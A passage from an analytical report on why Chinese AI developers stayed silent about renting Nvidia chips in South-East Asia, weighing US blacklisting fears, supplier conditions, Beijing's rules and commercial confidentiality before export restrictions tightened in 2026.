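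Companies' statements after the announcement fit the explanation better. Chan reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, spoke openly to investors about "leasing or building capacities outside of China". But Lau also had to explain slower training to shareholders, so he might have said the same thing even if Tencent had not feared publicity earlier.

The explanation also fits large companies better than small ones. News that ByteDance was using 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia could plausibly change a senator's vote. News of INF Tech's 2,300 chips was less likely to, and INF Tech would have benefited from the larger companies' silence even if it had disclosed its own deal.

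Fear of being put on a US list gives a company a more individual reason to stay quiet, because a listing hurts the company that attracted attention. After BIS's written warning in May 2025, companies knew that they could rent computing power lawfully and still lose access to American goods. When BIS listed Apex in November 2026, it showed that it could do this to a Chinese group's purchasing company.

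No document shows a renter hiding for this reason. The best-documented reaction to a listing comes from the server trade. *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* (Haslam 2026) describes a company that changed its name after the US government blacklisted its Chinese parent. But that company bought chips rather than renting them, and the damage had already begun when it changed its name.

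Chinese advisers knew about these risks and did not recommend secrecy. Niu Dongfang, of Shanghai University of International Business and Economics, wrote *美国人工智能管控政策与企业出海风险* (2026), a guide to American AI controls for a Shanghai government service that helps companies expand abroad. Niu warned that companies building data centres overseas could face checks on customers' identities and that suppliers might refuse to sell them even harmless goods because of doubts about the end user. Niu advised planning for these risks early, and thought that registering a company in another country was becoming less effective at avoiding regulators.

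Fear of American spying could also explain why companies prefer to rent in third countries rather than the United States. Tan thought it was "most likely" the reason. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government obtain information about foreigners abroad from US cloud providers. Cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what customers run, but Tan notes that they technically can.

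This is reasonable, but Tan cites no company or document in support, and Tencent's largest known rental, from Oracle, counts against it. Oracle is American, so Washington could presumably demand information from it about Tencent even if the chips are in South-East Asia. A company that mainly feared American intelligence would have been safer with Datasection. Tencent may have accepted the risk because few other operators could supply 100,000 chips. Renting in Asia also has more ordinary explanations, including price and that American AI developers had already reserved much of the capacity in America.

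Tan also called the rentals "not clandestine or illicit". They were generally lawful in May 2026, but "not clandestine" is harder to defend for the developer in Kuala Lumpur.

### Suppliers, operators and lenders

The Malaysian rental is the clearest example of secrecy meant to protect a supply of chips. People involved said the switch to a local company was a response to the suppliers' stricter audits, and the registry confirms that the company existed. Protecting the supply also best explains why the request came from the operator.

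By November 2026 operators had much more to fear from their suppliers. Nvidia had told cloud companies to provide at least 51% of their services to customers without ties to China, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report. Nvidia's sales staff and regional offices passed this on orally, without an official document. Operators therefore had to guess what counted as a tie to China, and outsiders had no written rule to consult.

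Sellers of Nvidia's chips then reportedly went further, refusing to supply operators that would rent any of the chips' capacity to Chinese companies. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) summarises the CNBC report, which relied on two people familiar with the matter. Under such a condition, an operator could lose its supplier for renting sixty chips to a Chinese start-up, though the November 2026 rule would not require a licence for that rental.

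An operator now has a strong motive to keep a Chinese tenant's name out of its documents. But these conditions became public only in November 2026, so they are poor evidence of why Tencent and INF Tech were quiet in 2025. A wish to protect the supplier does not explain INF Tech's silence, because the server maker Aivres had found the customer. It also poorly explains Alibaba's silence if Nvidia's own sales team introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang.

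The argument that silence protects lenders is weaker still, because a bank would usually want to know who is really paying. It might want to keep that from everyone else, since publicity could lead to restrictions that stop the rent payments. This is a guess, as no lender in these cases has said so.

### What Beijing restricts

Beijing has restricted the chips that Chinese companies buy and install much more than those they rent abroad. It appears to have published no ban on renting foreign computing power, and several signs suggest that it tolerates the practice.

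Chinese regulators have pressed companies over their chip purchases since at least September 2024, when they steered AI companies away from Nvidia's H20, then the best chip it could sell in China (Meyer, 2024, *Nvidia shares fall and its Chinese rivals soar*). In August 2025 officials sent companies letters asking why they bought H20s and whether they could use Chinese chips instead. The strictest guidance still covered only sensitive uses, according to *China urges firms avoid Nvidia H20 chips* (2025), a Bloomberg story published by Advisor Perspectives. The following month the internet regulator told companies including Alibaba to cancel their orders for another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses*).

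The guidance then became stricter for publicly funded projects. *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025), a Reuters story in The Jakarta Post, reported that the guidance covered even the B200 and H200, which American rules already kept out of China but which were widely available on the grey market. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove their foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, according to eWeek's *China Blocks Foreign AI Chips in State Data Centers*. Regulators also barred ByteDance, a private company, from using Nvidia chips in new data centres, according to two of its employees cited in The Standard's *Chinese regulators block ByteDance from using Nvidia chips, The Information reports*.

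Reporters learned about most of these decisions from unnamed people, because Beijing did not publish them. Beijing could also have discouraged renting without outsiders hearing about it. But if it did, it seems to have tolerated firms that rented anyway. ByteDance went on to plan its cluster with Aolani, which Trivium China's *ByteDance taps cloud loophole to access Nvidia chips* (2026) describes as a Singaporean cloud provider. Tan counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations that had sought restricted American technology through clouds in third countries. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data centre company GDS, told Asia Times on the record that "you can export your data to train your model" and then bring the model back. He also sits on the board of DayOne, which runs data centres in Johor, so he has a commercial interest in the practice but should know whether it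 is common.

China's commerce ministry also promised countermeasures if the US enforced its new limits on renting computing offshore (Stanciuc 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). Beijing would be unlikely to threaten retaliation if it wanted Chinese companies to stop renting, though it might also object on principle to American rules that apply in other countries.

Chinese law restricts some of what a company may send to a rented server abroad. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI 企业出海（三）*, a guide by the law firm Han Kun, that companies need a licence from a provincial commerce department to export certain technologies. These include parallel processing for computers that perform at least 97 trillion operations a second. One H100 does about twenty times that with 8-bit numbers, although the threshold was probably written for more precise arithmetic.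 The lawyers say regulators increasingly ask whether a foreign organisation has gained a technical capability, even if no source code has crossed the border. They consider it a risk to deploy a model on foreign servers when this gives a foreign organisation access to the weights or algorithms.

A developer that uploads its own code to rented chips and controls the account can argue that it has handed nothing over. This is harder to argue if it rents through a local company, because that company is a foreign organisation and might be running the model. An intermediary that reduced attention from American suppliers could therefore have created a problem in China. The Han Kun lawyers also tell clients to be more careful when somebody buys or uses computing power on another's behalf, which is roughly the opposite of what the Malaysian data centre recommended.

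Building abroad involves more Chinese paperwork than renting. Zhong Lun (2026), another law firm, describes investment rules in force since 1 July 2026, under which a company that skips the required approval or filing can be fined and made to sell its foreign assets. A company building its own data centre in Johor would have to follow these rules, but an ordinary rental would probably not need such an approval because the rules concern investment.

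Renting may get harder if Beijing tightens its control of AI models. In the early summer of 2026, officials discussed limiting foreign access to China's best models, including unreleased ones, according to three people cited in AsiaOne's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports that by October, proposed export restrictions covered foundation models and large computing clusters. If officials decided that training a model in Malaysia counted as exporting it, Chinese developers would have a reason to hide their rentals from Beijing as well.

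The start-up Manus shows how a company can end up in trouble with both governments. Its founders dissolved the Chinese company, moved the core team to Singapore and set up a new holding company there and in the Cayman Islands. China still blocked its sale to an American company for about $2 billion. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) points out that when one government claims authority over a restructured company, the other gains evidence that the company never really left. Alibaba's chain through the Cayman Islands and Singapore is much less ambitious, since Apex's filings name Alibaba as Apex's parent. But a company has good reason to say little to anyone about a local subsidiary that has to look Singaporean to Nvidia while still looking Chinese to Beijing.

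Pressure from Beijing is therefore a plausible reason for companies to play down their use of Nvidia chips, particularly chips installed in China. It is a weak explanation for their silence about rentals abroad before November 2026, because Beijing does not seem to have objected to those rentals.

### Confidentiality and company filings

Commercial confidentiality is the best-documented explanation. Datasection's notices record that the customer asked to remain anonymous. They also omit the name of the company that supplied the interim servers, as one would expect if Datasection treats all its partners' names as private.

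However, confidentiality agreements rarely include the reasons for them. Tencent might have asked for one because it always does or because it feared Congress, and Datasection's notice would read the same either way. The notices omit the customer's nationality, which is weak evidence of more than an ordinary wish for privacy.

Chinese companies prefer to tell investors about their own chips. In a letter to shareholders filed in Hong Kong in May 2026, Alibaba wrote that its T-Head chips were being produced at scale and were supplying its cloud with high-performance computing. Its website said that its public cloud had more than 100,000 of these chips, and that its chief executive, Eddie Wu, believed they gave the company "structural independence" over its supply of AI computing. But in November, Wu expected the American limits on foreign rentals to affect Alibaba's products the following year.

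Both statements could be true, since Alibaba might run finished models on its own chips and train new ones on Nvidia's. But the warning could have surprised an investor who relied on the claim of independence. The most revealing filings about Alibaba's computing abroad were Apex's, in Singapore's company register, where few of Alibaba's shareholders would think to look.

Confidentiality is probably enough to explain why Tencent, ByteDance and INF Tech stayed silent. All three could keep a rental private by not announcing it, and the law did not require them to disclose it. Confidentiality alone does not explain why the developer in Kuala Lumpur created a company to avoid scrutiny.

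### How much suspicion silence deserves

Any of these firms could be hiding something unlawful, but silence is very weak evidence of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese companies have made 2,000 offshore deals and that 5% of them, or 100, are unlawful. The companies stay silent about all 100 unlawful deals and about 95% of the 1,900 lawful ones, or 1,805. Of the 1,905 deals kept quiet, 100 are unlawful, so learning that a company is silent about a deal raises the probability that the deal is unlawful only from 5% to 5.25%.

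Even that may be too much, because people who break American rules do not always hide it. AsiaOne's account of the rush for capacity mentions a Chinese university on a US blacklist whose procurement records show that it bought H200 chips in October 2026. If only 90% of unlawful renters in the example stayed silent, silence would point very slightly towards innocence, and the suspicion would fall to about 4.7%.

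More specific behaviour, such as using a front company, is better evidence of an unlawful deal. If half of the unlawful renters used a front but only 5% of the lawful ones did, an investigator would find 50 unlawful deals among 145 with a front, or about 34%. If 20% of the lawful renters used one, that share would drop to about 12%. The Malaysian rental was apparently lawful and used a front, so investigators should not assume that fronts are rare among lawful renters.

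Megaspeed deserves more suspicion than the other operators because of the gap between its imports and its known data centre capacity, but false papers or missing chips would be much stronger evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* describes unrelated smuggling schemes in which companies misdeclared shipments or removed the chips from servers after an inspection. A lawful renter has little reason to do either, and nobody has published evidence that Megaspeed did.

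Some companies may also have kept quiet because they did not know whether their deals were lawful. The dispute among officials that Hawkins reported in June 2026 was over purchases by Chinese subsidiaries, not rentals. But a company that had paid for most of an operator's machines, as Alibaba may have done at Megaspeed, could not be sure whether an official would consider the deal a rental or a purchase.

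### Whether secrecy protected the companies

Secrecy probably helped individual companies for a while. Of the named renters in the first table, only Alibaba is known to have had a unit put on the Entity List over its arrangement. The others could rent for months or years before BIS acted, and computing power is most valuable while the chips are new.

Openness probably would not have saved the large rentals, because members of Congress objected to Chinese companies using the chips at all. Democratic Senator Ron Wyden, quoted by Asia Times, said that foreign countries should not get around export bans "just by accessing servers over the internet". A public register of Chinese tenants would not have answered that objection, and it might have given him more examples. The House had already voted to restrict remote access in 2024, before reporters had exposed any of the deals in the table. The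 Information reported that officials were drafting their own restrictions by late August 2026, so the idea predated the November scandal.

Secrecy more likely affected how broad the restrictions were. BIS could have required licences only for data centres with large Chinese tenants, but it also required them for advanced chips going to anyone in five countries, which it said posed an "unacceptable risk of diversion", according to *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026), an Al Jazeera story. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer mentioned smuggling through South-East Asia and remote access together when explaining the new rules to CNBC. An official who cannot tell from the records whether Alibaba is using a server in Malaysia remotely or someone is about to smuggle it to China has some reason to treat both as one problem.

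Smuggling would have given BIS a reason to act against those countries even if every lawful renter had published its contracts. But reliable records of tenants and machines would have made it easier to exempt honest operators. In late November, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said Washington would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). If it does, operators that can show where their chips are will be in a better position to argue that the new controls should not cover them.

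Much of the harm has fallen on companies that kept smaller secrets or none. Since the rule took effect, sellers have offered thousands of B300 chips for sale, many of them meant for data centres with Chinese customers, and Stan reports that rental prices for the chip have fallen by about 7% in a month. Lower prices reduce operators' income whether or not they ever hid a tenant. A small Chinese start-up may lose more, because even though it can still lawfully rent sixty chips, it may not find an operator whose supplier will allow it.
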